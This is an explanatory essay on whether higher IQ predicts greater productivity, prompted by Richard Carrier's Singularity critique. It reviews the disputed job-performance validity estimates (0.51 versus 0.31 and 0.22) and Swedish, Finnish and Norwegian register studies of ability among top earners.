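# Are the most intelligent people the most productive, and could machines make better use of intelligence?

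## The claim and what it means

Psychologists have long studied how well people's intelligence test scores predict what they go on to produce. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether a more intelligent machine would get more done, and whether a machine could get more done with the same intelligence. Both questions came up in an exchange that began with "Are We Doomed", an essay the historian Richard Carrier published on 5 June 2009. Part of it dealt with the Singularity, the idea that machines able to design better machines will set off a runaway acceleration of technology. A reader later posted that passage on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in a thread titled *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*, and asked what others thought.

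Carrier thought that believers in the Singularity relied on two bad assumptions: that intelligence can grow without limit, and that high IQ predicts faster technological progress. He wrote that history disproves the second, because people "ten times smarter than people like me" have not made more discoveries or invented more technologies, and by some accounts they often achieve less than people of more modest (though still high) intelligence. He did expect machines to outthink humans within fifty to a hundred years and technology to advance faster. But he thought that known trends, such as the steady doubling of computer power, already accounted for the acceleration, and that physical limits and cost would end it.

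Much of the response was hostile. One commenter restated Carrier's claim as "the most remarkably intelligent people do not tend to be the most productive" and said the obvious next question was whether we can "design machines that use their intelligence more productively than humans". Given how human brains work, this sounded much easier to the commenter than building an AI that is more intelligent in a humanlike way.

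The commenter's restatement is broader than Carrier's original claim. Carrier wrote about technological and scientific output, but "productive" also covers surgeons, managers and insurance salespeople. Patent studies therefore bear directly on Carrier's claim, while salary studies bear mostly on the commenter's version. Carrier also gave no examples of the very intelligent people he had in mind and no figures for their output, so the claim needs definitions before it can be tested.

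### What an IQ score measures

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. General cognitive ability is what tests of reasoning, vocabulary, number and spatial skill measure in common, and IQ is a score for it. The score reflects a person's rank in the population, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 15. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 16% of people score above 115, which is 1 SD above the mean. About 2.3% score above 130, and about one person in 740 scores above 145.

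A correlation, written *r*, shows how closely two measures go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If both measures are in SDs and the relation is a straight line, *r* is the slope of that line. With *r* = 0.5, people with an IQ of 130 (2 SD above the mean) would average 1 SD above the mean in output, with wide scatter. When the second measure is performance at work, psychologists call the correlation the test's validity, and they still dispute its size. A single *r* for a whole population describes the overall slope but cannot show whether the line flattens near the top, a limit that matters a good deal for Carrier's claim.

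"Ten times smarter" has no meaning on the IQ scale. An IQ of 0 is a point 6.67 SD below the mean, not the absence of intelligence, so an IQ of 200 is not twice an IQ of 100. A commenter in *Richard Carrier on the Singularity* took the phrase literally and calculated that Carrier would need an IQ below 25 for anyone on record to be ten times smarter. Another replied that ten times as hot as 12°C is not 120°C. The correct figure, counted from absolute zero, is nearly 2,600°C, but IQ can't be corrected this way because nobody knows where zero intelligence lies.

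Commenters tried several ways to give "ten times smarter" a workable meaning. One read it as ten times rarer, which compares someone at the 99th percentile with someone at the 99.9th, or an IQ of about 135 with one of about 146. Another preferred to multiply the logarithm of the odds by ten, which takes a person from the top tenth of the population to about one in 3 billion, or from an IQ of 119 to roughly 193. The phrase can therefore mean a gap of 11 points or one of 74. On the smaller gap, Carrier is making the rather mild claim that people at 146 do not visibly outproduce people at 135. The claim looked trivially wrong to one participant if "ten times smarter" means ten times faster, or ten minds working in parallel, since a chemist with ten times as many working hours in the day would presumably discover more.

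Intelligence is also hard to measure at the extreme top, where the claim is supposed to apply. Test makers set their scales by testing a sample of the population. In a sample of 2,000 people, they should expect about 45 to score above 130, about three above 145 and, most likely, nobody above 160, so a score of 160 rests on extrapolation. A test also has a limited number of hard questions, and two people who answer everything correctly get the same score even if one is more intelligent. Ordinary measurement error is several points, which is enough to hide the difference between 155 and 160 in a single sitting.

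Scores above 200 are even less reliable. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and that is roughly nine times the number of people alive. Most of the famous scores that high come from an older formula for children, which divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old scored 200. Such a score shows that the child was precocious, but not how they would rank among adults.

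This matters because people often cite record scores as evidence for the claim. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Venkatesh Rao pointed to the many sad or unimpressive lives of people with Guinness-record IQs as a sign that "intelligence has diminishing returns even in our own environment." He added that someone twice as smart who expected to be twice as successful might be disappointed. The inference is weak even if every life story is accurate, because the scores are doubtful and the cases are few. A record book also lists people who are famous for a score, and would miss someone equally able who was famous for proving a great theorem.

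### What counts as productive

Productivity means valued output per person, per hour or per unit of cost. Researchers rarely measure it directly, so they use proxies, each with a flaw that could create or hide the pattern Carrier described.

Research on hiring relies heavily on supervisors' ratings, which exist for almost any job but have a maximum score. If good work earns five out of five, a worker who does three times as much also gets five, so the ratings don't distinguish the best producers from the merely good. Counting output, such as parcels sorted or claims processed, avoids that problem. But counting works best when the units are all alike, and exceptional ability seldom has much room to show in jobs with identical units.

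Researchers usually measure productivity in invention and science by counting patents and papers, which come closest to what Carrier had in mind. A patent count gives a trivial improvement the same weight as the transistor. The main problem with paper counts is how they assign credit. If ten people sign one article, a simple count credits each of them with a full article, and the usual number of authors per article varies widely between fields.

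Earnings are the easiest measure of productivity to get for whole populations, because tax authorities record them. In a textbook competitive market, an employer pays a worker an hourly wage equal to the value of what the worker's last hour adds. Real pay also depends on bargaining, occupation and how much of the work's benefit anyone can charge for. A mathematician whose theorem every engineer uses for free receives almost none of its value. A litigator who wins a large sum for a client may earn a great deal even though the total wealth of the two sides hardly changes.

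Pay can differ from what people produce, so earnings can understate or overstate the output of the highest scorers. If many of them chose university research over banking, earnings would level off at the top of the ability scale even if output did not. If they instead took well-paid jobs competing for existing wealth, earnings would keep rising while their contribution stayed flat. A plateau in pay is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of a plateau in output.

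### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that the most intelligent people are not the most productive can mean at least three things, and people who agree with it often have different meanings in mind.

The claim can mean that ability matters little anywhere on the scale. A correlation near zero between test scores and output, across people of all levels of ability, would support this, and a clear upward slope would refute it. The sample has to be broad because employers who select for ability hire people with a narrow range of scores. Studying only those people lowers the correlation, an effect called range restriction, even where ability matters a great deal.

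The claim can also mean that ability matters only up to some level, which is the plateau reading. One commenter in *Richard Carrier on the Singularity* accepted as a fact that being somewhat above average brings a large advantage in many domains, while being far above average brings little or nothing more. The commenter guessed that very high scores might involve a trade-off with brain functions that IQ tests do not measure. Or something like Amdahl's law might apply, the rule in computing that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. Another participant added a social cause. A very clever person may see a better way of doing things but then have to spend years persuading everyone else, much as power tools would be useless in the Stone Age without anywhere to charge the batteries.

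To support a plateau, a study would have to find flat output among people well above average, using a test hard enough to tell them apart and a measure of output whose ceiling they don't reach. If output keeps rising within the top 1%, there is no plateau at the 99th percentile, though there could be one higher up. A curve that becomes less steep is harder to interpret. IQ scores are rankings fitted to a bell curve, so no fact settles whether the step from 130 to 145 is as large as the step from 100 to 115. A different scale could turn a bending line into a straight one, but it couldn't make a flat section rise, so "no further gain" is a more robust finding than "diminishing returns". Carrier's suggestion that the very brightest often produce less is a stronger claim than a plateau, and would require evidence that output falls at the highest scores.

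The last possibility is that ability helps at every level, but the top scorer is still seldom the top producer because other things matter too. If so, average productivity would keep rising with scores all the way up, but few of the highest scorers would be among the biggest producers. Evidence against this would be a large overlap between the two groups, or a point above which higher scores no longer went with higher productivity.

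Carrier's argument depends heavily on which of these is true. He wanted to show that more intelligence would not bring faster technological progress. If ability matters little, or stops mattering, he has some support. If ability helps all the way up and the lists of the smartest and the most productive people merely differ, he has none, because an extra unit of ability still brings extra output on average. "The smartest people aren't the most productive" would be true in all three cases, so someone could show only that the lists differ and then argue as if ability mattered little or stopped mattering.

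Even a real plateau among humans would not show that machines would plateau at the same point. One commenter objected that Carrier took a notion of "smarter" that can only distinguish humans from one another and applied it to something outside the human range. Another asked why people who hear that a limit exists conclude that it is low.

### What "more productively" could mean for a machine

The commenter's question about machines is also ambiguous, because using intelligence more productively could mean producing more output per unit of ability, per hour or per dollar.

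The first of these is closest to the wording. It concerns how much accepted work a person or system produces for a given level of measured ability. Measuring that ability is difficult because IQ ranks people against other people, so it doesn't apply to machines. As the essay *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless* says, IQ tests "are designed for humans… not machines", and algorithms have long been able to outscore people on them. The essay describes a hypothetical machine intelligence quotient, a test on which a machine could not use its special advantages to cheat, and raises the question of how anyone would design one that still worked at the extremes.

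A workable substitute is to find people and systems with similar scores on the same test, give them the same work, and count how much of it the client, editor or employer accepts. If the systems get more accepted, they turn ability into output better than people do. If a system outscores people but gets less of its work accepted, that would suggest either that people make better use of their ability or that the test overstates the ability of machines.

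Output per hour is simpler to measure, and it is easier for a machine to beat a person on it. Computers are fast, and a company can run many copies at once, so a machine could produce more per hour without making better use of intelligence in any interesting sense. The comparison also depends on whose hours are counted. In an invented example, a consultant paid $50 an hour takes an hour and a half to write a report that the client accepts, so the report costs $75. A machine with the same test scores writes ten reports an hour at a running cost of $1 each, and one of the ten is good enough. A reviewer, also paid $50 an hour, needs 12 minutes to check each one.

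The machine produces one accepted report per hour of running time, while the consultant produces two-thirds of a report per hour. At equal scores, the machine does much worse than the consultant per report attempted. It also costs more, because the review takes two hours and brings the price of the one good report to $110. If the reviewer could check each report in three minutes, the price would fall to $35 and the machine would be cheaper than the consultant, even though its ability, speed and success rate had not changed.

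A firm choosing between a person and a machine would compare output per dollar, counting the cost of checking, corrections and hardware as well as the cost of running the system. Carrier observed that nobody builds moon-sized computers, although the technology already allows for larger machines, and he thought that believers in the Singularity overlook "what things cost". A commenter replied that a giant computer is a bad buy only while making components smaller and faster is a cheaper way to get the same performance.

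## Test scores and performance at work

Most of the evidence on ability at work comes from validity studies. A psychologist gives a test to a group of workers, collects a measure of how well each does the job (usually a supervisor's rating) and correlates the two. Much of this literature concerns one test, the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service used to steer job seekers towards suitable work. The service has run some 750 validity studies on the test since the 1940s, according to *Validity Generalization Applied to the GATB*, a chapter in a National Academies Press report.

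For more than twenty years, the standard figure for the validity of general cognitive ability as a predictor of job performance was 0.51. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) took this figure from the GATB studies. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis that Sackett co-wrote, pooled the results of studies from this century only and found a validity of 0.22.

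Workers 1 SD above the mean in ability would average about half an SD above the mean in performance if the correlation between the two is 0.51, and about a fifth of an SD if it is 0.22. If 0.22 is right, the view that ability matters little anywhere on the scale is much more plausible than it seemed in 1998.

### How 0.28 became 0.51

In the studies behind the figure of 0.51, the average observed correlation between workers' test scores and their job performance was 0.28. Two corrections raised it to 0.51.

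One correction adjusts for noise in the supervisors' ratings, which makes the observed correlation weaker than the real one. Two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at only about 0.6, so researchers usually treat 0.60 as the ratings' reliability and divide the observed correlation by its square root. This raises the correlation from 0.28 to 0.36 (0.28 / √0.60). Few people in the field object to this step, though some prefer a reliability of 0.52, which would give 0.39.

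The other correction deals with range restriction, and this is the one in dispute. It estimates what the correlation would be among all the applicants, whose scores may be more spread out than those of the people who got the job. The textbook formula is:

corrected *r* = *Ur* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among the workers, and *U* is the SD of test scores among applicants divided by the SD among workers. The formula assumes that an extra point on the test goes with the same extra performance in both groups. When scores are more spread out, they account for more of the differences in performance.

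John Hunter, who made the original estimate in 1983, put *U* at 1.5. With *r* at 0.36, the formula gives 0.54 divided by 1.08, or 0.50, slightly below his published 0.51.

### Why the correction was too large

Sackett and his colleagues accept the formula but dispute the value of *U*. The example of an invented firm shows why that value matters so much.

Suppose the firm gives the test to all its applicants and hires the top half. The SD among the new staff is then 0.60 of the applicants' SD, so *U* is 1.67, and an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.46. Now suppose the firm has never used the test and hires the 30% of applicants who do best in interviews, and that interview scores correlate 0.50 with what applicants would have scored on the test. If a psychologist later tests the staff, their SD will be about 0.90 of the applicants' SD, so *U* is 1.11, and the same 0.30 becomes only 0.33.

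The GATB studies resemble the firm that interviews. About 80% of them tested people who already had the job, and in the rest the employers never saw the scores. Hunter's *U* could be right only if the employers hired on something that correlated at least 0.80 with the GATB and rejected nearly everyone who applied. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues found between two different selection methods was around 0.50.

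Hunter had no data on applicants, so to get his figure he pooled the workers from all the jobs in the collection and treated the spread of their test scores as the applicants' spread. In effect, this compared the spread among welders with the spread across the whole workforce, although people who apply to be welders are more alike than the workforce as a whole.

Other researchers had some applicant data but applied it too widely. One meta-analysis had data on the narrowing of scores for only 20 of its 120 European studies. The researchers applied the average *U* from those 20, 1.61, to all 120, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees. Together with the correction for noisy ratings, this raised an observed correlation from 0.29 to 0.62.

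Sackett and colleagues corrected for noisy ratings but not for range restriction. Their estimates were 0.32 for the older GATB studies, 0.27 for the newer ones, 0.40 for a European collection and 0.28 for a British one. The average, weighted by the number of people, was 0.31. Most of the fall from 0.51 comes from dropping Hunter's range correction, which lowers the figure to 0.36. Nearly all the rest comes from counting every job in the older GATB studies, whereas Hunter's figure covered only jobs of medium complexity.

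### The case for a higher figure

Several psychologists think this went too far. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) describes how scores can vary much less among current employees than among applicants, even if the employer didn't use the test in hiring. This can happen if the employer used something very similar to the test or was extremely selective.

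Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, added that employers select for ability even without a test, because they consider education and interviews, which both partly reflect it. People also move towards jobs that match their ability, so workers in any one occupation end up more alike in ability than the general population. He also objected to the treatment of job complexity. Ability predicts performance better in complex jobs, so he argued that a figure for jobs of medium complexity is not comparable with a figure for all jobs.

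The strongest reply on the data came from Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. The GATB manual gives the standard deviation of scores for every sample, and Hunter used those numbers. Ones and Viswesvaran argued that if workers' scores really do span a narrower range, the correlation among workers is too low whatever the cause, and that researchers should not discard the measurement because the cause is hard to imagine. Sackett and colleagues had defended making no correction as the conservative choice. Ones and Viswesvaran replied that "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates." They preferred the figures of Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), who had argued that earlier meta-analyses set the correlation about 25% too low. Correcting for that would raise 0.51 to the middle 0.60s.

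The critics disagree about why the scores would be so narrow. Kulikowski attributes this to sorting. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) also defends the higher figure, but reports that only 4% of the GATB studies concerned jobs requiring a degree. Cucina and Hayes thought it unlikely that people sort themselves by ability, because people judge their own ability poorly.

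Ones and Viswesvaran are right that the cause doesn't matter if the measurement is good, but the newer data on how narrow the scores were support Sackett. In *A reply to commentaries* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues repeated Hunter's procedure on the later GATB studies, which used the same methods on about 38,000 people. They reduced the pooled SD by 10%, because applicants for a particular job vary that much less than the workforce, and got an applicant SD only 6% larger than the workers'. Salgado and Moscoso had reviewed hundreds of technical reports from the older studies and found much less narrowing than Hunter had. With the same 10% adjustment, their figure makes *U* about 1.16.

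Putting that value into the formula raises the older GATB result from 0.32 to about 0.37. For a question about people in general, the whole workforce is arguably a better comparison than applicants for one job, and skipping the 10% adjustment gives about 0.40. So Sackett's estimate of 0.31 is probably somewhat low for twentieth-century jobs, but these data give little support for 0.51, let alone 0.65.

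The critics also cited evidence that studies of applicants and of current employees give similar correlations, which would suggest that the range of scores is similarly narrow in both. Sackett and colleagues answered that this evidence mixes studies in which employers hired on the test with studies in which they didn't. A 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and others, which separated the two, found an average correlation of 0.34 among current employees and 0.30 among applicants whose scores played no part in hiring, but 0.26 where employers had used the test to hire. This is the pattern to expect if hiring on a test narrows the range of scores more than other ways of hiring do. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, also traced overcorrection to the use of national norms where recent data on local applicants were needed.

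### The drop to 0.22

The dispute over corrections can't explain why studies from this century find lower correlations, because the uncorrected correlations are lower too. *A Contemporary Look* reports an uncorrected average of 0.16 across 153 samples and 40,740 people. Correcting all the studies for noisy ratings, and only the studies of applicants for range restriction, raised it to 0.22. If current employees' scores were as narrowly spread as in Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis, the corrected average would still be only about 0.25.

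Ones and Viswesvaran objected that the sample in an early version of this work was skewed. They argued that psychologists had largely settled the importance of ability by 2000, so later studies might come disproportionately from people trying to show that some new test improves on predictions from ability alone. Sackett's team compared studies that had found such a benefit, studies that had looked for one and found none, and studies that had never addressed the question. Validity did not differ among the three groups. It also did not differ significantly between unpublished studies from consultants and published studies.

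The reason for the fall is less clear. In an earlier article on the practical consequences of the new figures, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) passed on the suggestion that work has changed. On this account, there is less manufacturing and more teamwork, so supervisors now rate people on cooperation and helpfulness, which depend less on ability, as well as on the quantity and quality of what they make. The critics find this odd because jobs have also become more complex, which should make ability more important. Both could be true if the ratings have changed more than the work has.

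The corrected correlations also varied around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 after allowing for chance differences between samples. About a tenth of workplaces would therefore have a correlation below 0.08, and another tenth would have one above 0.36.

### Doing the task and getting a good rating

In *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, Hunter (1986) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that cognitive ability predicts performance on work samples much better than it predicts supervisors' ratings. A work sample is a standard task from the job, such as repairing a radio, that a trained observer scores against a checklist.

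Cucina and Hayes recalculated the gap from data that Hunter had published three years earlier. Ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests (11 studies, 3,281 people) and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings (12 studies, 3,605 people). Neither figure is corrected for range restriction, so the gap doesn't depend on that disputed step. In the US Army's Project A, a large research programme of the 1980s, ability correlated 0.15 with a measure based on supervisors' and peers' ratings. It correlated 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, a score that combined hands-on tests with knowledge tests and some ratings. Both Project A figures are corrected for range restriction, but the uncorrected figure for soldiering proficiency was still 0.47.

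Hunter's explanation was that more able people learn more about the work, and people who know more about the work do it better. He used path analysis, a method that splits a correlation into the routes by which one thing might affect another. In civilian jobs, he estimated that job knowledge had a correlation of 0.80 with ability and 0.80 with performance. If ability affected performance only through job knowledge, the correlation between ability and performance would be the product of these two figures, 0.64.

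The route is plausible, but those numbers are probably too high. Cucina and Hayes averaged the correlations between ability and job knowledge in Hunter's earlier data and got 0.50. Training studies support the basic idea more directly. Across ten US Navy schools with 26,097 trainees, the correlation between ability and success in training was about 0.55. The armed forces use test scores to select recruits, so a large range correction is easier to defend there than in the GATB studies.

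Supervisors may respond to job knowledge as well as to the work. Hunter (1983), in *A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance*, pooled 14 studies and compared two accounts. Knowledge may affect ratings only through performance, or supervisors may also give higher ratings to people who know more than others who perform equally well. If the second account is right, even the modest correlation between ability and ratings partly reflects an impression of competence.

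If ability improves performance mainly by helping people learn, it should matter more in jobs where there is more to learn. When a job takes most people a week to master, being able to master it in three days makes little difference. This would help explain why ability predicts performance better in complex jobs. It may also explain why tests of job knowledge, with a correlation of about 0.40, now predict performance better than ability tests do. Cucina and Hayes pointed out that an employer who replaces an ability test with a knowledge test is still selecting for ability to some extent.

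Sackett and colleagues interpret the hands-on results differently. A soldier who is watched while repairing a radio for twenty minutes is probably trying hard, so the test measures the soldier's best performance. A supervisor's rating covers months of ordinary days, when effort varies. Cucina and Hayes doubted that people try their hardest in a study they know is only for research, and noted that personality also predicts hands-on scores.

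Productivity depends more on what people do on ordinary days than on what they can do in a test. Someone who could write an excellent report but seldom finishes one has low output, and a hands-on test would miss this. Supervisors' ratings are also a poor record of output, because supervisors see only part of what people do and disagree about what they see. The correlation between ability and a year's output may well lie between the correlations found with ratings and with hands-on tests.

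### From a correlation to an amount of output

The gain in output from hiring by test scores depends on how much workers differ in productivity, as well as on how closely scores correlate with performance. If the best person on an assembly line can produce only slightly more than the worst, even a perfect test would gain the employer very little.

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, estimated how much output varies between workers. Excluding sales, the standard deviation was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in complex ones. It was considerably larger in sales. They adjusted the figures for measurement error, which makes the differences between workers look larger, and for range restriction, which makes them look smaller.

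The expected gain is the correlation, times the SD of output, times the number of SDs of extra ability. For 1 SD more ability it comes to:

| Job | SD of output | Gain at *r* = 0.22 | Gain at *r* = 0.31 | Gain at *r* = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 19% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Medium complexity | 32% | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Complex | 48% | 11% | 15% | 24% |

In a hypothetical engineering office where the average engineer completes 100 designs a year, engineers 1 SD above the office average in ability would average about 111 designs at the lowest correlation and 124 at the highest. Engineers 3 SD above would average about 132 and 173, respectively. An engineer 1 SD above average in output, for whatever reason, completes 148. At the lowest correlation, then, the expected gain from 3 SD of extra ability is smaller than the ordinary gap between a typical engineer and a fairly productive one.

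These numbers are rough, and some of the errors probably make the gains look too small. The correlation of 0.22 is an average over all sorts of jobs, and the correlation in complex jobs is probably higher. It also comes mainly from ratings. If output correlated with ability as strongly as hands-on test scores do (0.49), 1 SD more ability in a complex job would go with 24% more output.

The SDs of ability are relative to people in the same line of work. If engineers had an average IQ of 120 and an SD of 12, an engineer 3 SD above that average would have an IQ of 156, rather than the 145 that is 3 SD above the general population's average.

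### Whether the line bends

The calculation for 3 SD also assumes that each step in ability adds as much output as the one before. If output levels off among very able engineers, the estimated gains of 32% and 73% are too high.

Coward and Sackett tested the assumption in 1990 with GATB data and found no more departures from a straight line than chance would produce. This is decent evidence against a plateau at ordinary levels of ability. If slightly above-average ability were enough, the line would flatten across a range that includes a large share of workers, and a test on so much data should have detected it.

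It is much weaker evidence about the highest scorers. *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* criticises earlier tests of linearity as too insensitive to detect a change at the highest scores. The later GATB studies had 146 workers on average. If those workers had been typical of the population, about three in each study would have had an IQ above 130, and most studies would have had nobody above 145. Three people can't show much about how performance changes with intelligence at that level, particularly when their work is rated on a scale with a maximum score.

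Pooling the studies is of limited help because they probably include few people with exceptional scores. Among the 40,740 people in the meta-analysis of this century's research, about 55 would score above 145 if the group mirrored the population. That is roughly one for every three samples, and the samples cover different jobs and use different measures of performance. The GATB studies probably had a smaller proportion of such people, since most of the jobs were entry-level. Studies of current staff are also likely to miss exceptional people. As Ones and Viswesvaran noted, employers promote their best performers out of the job, and the strongest candidates may turn down the offer.

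A validity study also compares people only with others who do the same work. Schmidt and Hunter (2004), in *General mental ability in the world of work*, reported that ability predicts both the level of occupation people reach and their performance within it. If a very able hospital porter retrains as a surgeon, the value of their work may rise enormously, but a study of porters would not measure that gain.

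## Test scores, earnings, executives and inventors in national registers

A study of a whole population would capture the porter's move into surgery, because it compares people across all jobs. The Nordic countries are unusually well suited to such studies because their armed forces gave most young men an ability test for decades, and researchers can link the scores to tax records from twenty or more years later. The men took the test before their careers began, so high pay can't have raised their scores, although a good school or a well-off family might have raised both their scores and their pay. The registers also include the very highest earners, whom surveys tend to miss.

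Swedish conscripts took the test at 18 or 19. *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution* describes four parts with 40 questions each, covering logic, verbal ability, technical understanding and metal folding, which tests spatial ability. The military converted the results into a score from 1 to 9, called a stanine. Each score covers half an SD, except 1 and 9, which are open-ended. In theory about 4% of men get a 9, which corresponds to an IQ above roughly 126.

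### The plateau among Swedish earners

The register study that best fits Carrier's view is *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023). According to a passage quoted by the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023), they started with 670,203 men who entered the Swedish labour market between 1991 and 2003, and kept the 59,387 who had taken the conscription test and whose wages they could follow for 11 years around age 40. They then sorted these men by average wage and calculated the average test score at each wage level.

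For most of the wage range, men who earned more had clearly higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at roughly 1 SD above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2–3%, according to Linköping University (2023). Average ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, but less clearly.

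Keuschnigg and his colleagues had expected something like this, because they thought family background and early luck would matter more than ability at the top. They concluded that most people earn normal salaries that depend on their ability, but that above a certain wage, ability "play[s] no role in differentiating wages" (quoted in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*).

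The dip in the top 1% is less reliable than the plateau, which covers the whole top tenth, nearly 6,000 men. The top 1% contains about 590 men, so chance alone could move their average by about a tenth of a stanine in either direction.

### Finland and Norway

Within weeks, the economist Marko Terviö drew the same chart with Finnish data in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023). The Finnish and Swedish curves looked very similar for the bottom 90% of earners. In both countries, the average score was near 5 for the bottom half of earners and began to rise around the 40th percentile. Among the top 10%, the Finnish scores rose faster with earnings than they did lower down.

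Terviö also expressed ability as a percentile. Finns at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at the 60th percentile of ability. Those at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged the 68th, and the top 1% of earners averaged the 80th. In that top group, 29% of the men who had taken the test scored 9. In Sweden, by contrast, the share of men with a 9 was flat from the 90th to the 97th percentile of earnings and fell steeply above that.

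Terviö then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg for a larger study, *Steeper at the Top*, which came out online in 2024 and in print in 2025. It covers more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Results were very similar in the two countries, according to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*. The top 1% of earners scored about 1 SD higher than median earners, who scored about half an SD higher than the bottom 1%. Ability rose most steeply with earnings rank among the highest earners, and earnings rank rose most steeply with ability among the highest scorers. Almost none of the top earners had the lowest scores, but some men with high scores earned very little.

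Much of the steepening at the top could come from the use of ranks, rather than from ability mattering more among high earners. People on a bell curve are crowded in the middle and sparse towards the ends, so the step from the 98th to the 99th percentile is about eleven times as large, in SDs, as the step from the 50th to the 51st. If ability and earnings rank followed an ordinary bell-curve relation with a correlation of 0.42, men at the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings and in the top 1% would average about the 60th, 66th and 80th percentiles of ability, close to Terviö's figures of 60, 68 and 80.

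The upper half of the Finnish curve is thus close to what a straight-line relation would produce, though in the lower half ability hardly changes with earnings. The upper half contradicts a plateau but gives little support to increasing returns to ability. It also makes the Swedish result more striking, because a straight-line relation should have produced a steep rise there too.

### What could explain the disagreement

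The Swedish study and Terviö's first Finnish study differ in several ways:

| | Sweden (Keuschnigg and colleagues) | Finland (Terviö) |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the main sample | 59,387 | about 347,000 |
| Share of men tested | 94% | 80% |
| Time of the test | before military service | first weeks of service |
| Test | four parts | three parts |
| Score | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9, and a finer score |
| Pay | wages | wages and business income |
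| Age when earning | 11 years around 40 | 35 to 45 |
| Highest wages | recorded in full | top 1% replaced by that group's median |

Terviö checked some of these differences. Leaving out business income made little difference to the Finnish results, although it had seemed a likely explanation because it matters most for high earners. It also mattered little whether he used the nine-point scale or the finer score, measured earnings at ages 35–40 instead of 35–45, or kept only men with earnings data for all 11 years.

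Top-coding of the highest Finnish wages can't easily explain the gap either. Statistics Finland replaces each year's wages in the top 1% with the median of that group, perhaps to protect privacy. This hides differences among the highest earners and would, if anything, flatten the Finnish curve near the top.

Other explanations remain speculative. Business owners may be able to take their income as capital gains or dividends, which neither study includes in earnings, and the two countries may distinguish earnings from capital income differently. Terviö also raised the possibility that some future high earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test, which they took before service began, so their scores understate their ability. This would explain the difference between the countries only if careless test-taking were common among future top earners in Sweden but not in Finland. The lack of scores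 for 20% of Finnish men could also bias the results, but more than 85% of the top tenth of earners did take the test.

Evidence from Norway makes some of these explanations less likely. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* describes the Norwegian test as a compulsory part of conscription that most men took at about 18 or 19, with timed sections on arithmetic, word similarities and figures. The test resembles the Swedish one in coverage and timing, but the Norwegian results match the Finnish ones. The late Finnish test is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

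Persistent Ruminator's blog post *IQ & Income* suggests that career stage might explain why the Swedish and Finnish results differ, because the Swedish curve still rises near the top when wages are measured 20 years into a career. But the main Swedish result uses wages from around the age of 40, as the Finnish study does, so career stage doesn't explain much of the difference. The selection of the Swedish sample is a more serious possibility. The sample contains only about one in eleven of the men who entered the labour market in the chosen years, and Terviö did not try to copy that selection in Finland.

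Terviö could not think of an economic mechanism that would make ability matter at the top in Finland but not in Sweden. The Swedish researchers do not appear to have published a reply. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) published their procedure in *Replication package for Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg, and Marko Terviö*, so anyone with access to the Swedish registers could repeat it there. So far, two large samples show no plateau and one smaller sample shows one, so it is risky to treat the Swedish curve as a general fact about high earners.

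### How able are top earners, and how much do the ablest earn?

Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't test Carrier's claim, which was about how much the ablest people achieve. Testing that claim with pay data would mean looking at how much the ablest people earn, but Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how able the top earners are.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose 1,000 men have very high test scores and 9,000 have fairly high ones. Most of them earn €40,000 a year, some earn €80,000 and a few earn €200,000:

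| | Very high scores | Fairly high scores | Share with very high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men earning €40,000 | 670 | 8,010 | 8% |
| Men earning €80,000 | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| Men earning €200,000 | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Average pay | €56,800 | €45,600 | |

Average ability is the same among men earning €80,000 and men earning €200,000, so a chart of ability by pay would show a plateau. But the men with very high scores are three times as likely as the others to reach either level, and they earn 25% more on average. If 28 of them reached €200,000 instead of 30, average ability would dip at the top, although they would still be about three times as likely to get there.

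Bayes' rule gives the general relation. Among men at a given pay level:

odds of a very high score = odds in the whole group × (chance that a man with a very high score reaches this level ÷ chance that another man does)

In the example, the odds in the whole group are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the ratio of chances, which is 3, gives odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. If very high scores brought no advantage, the ratio would be 1. A plateau means only that the ratio has stopped rising with pay, so it could still be above 1.

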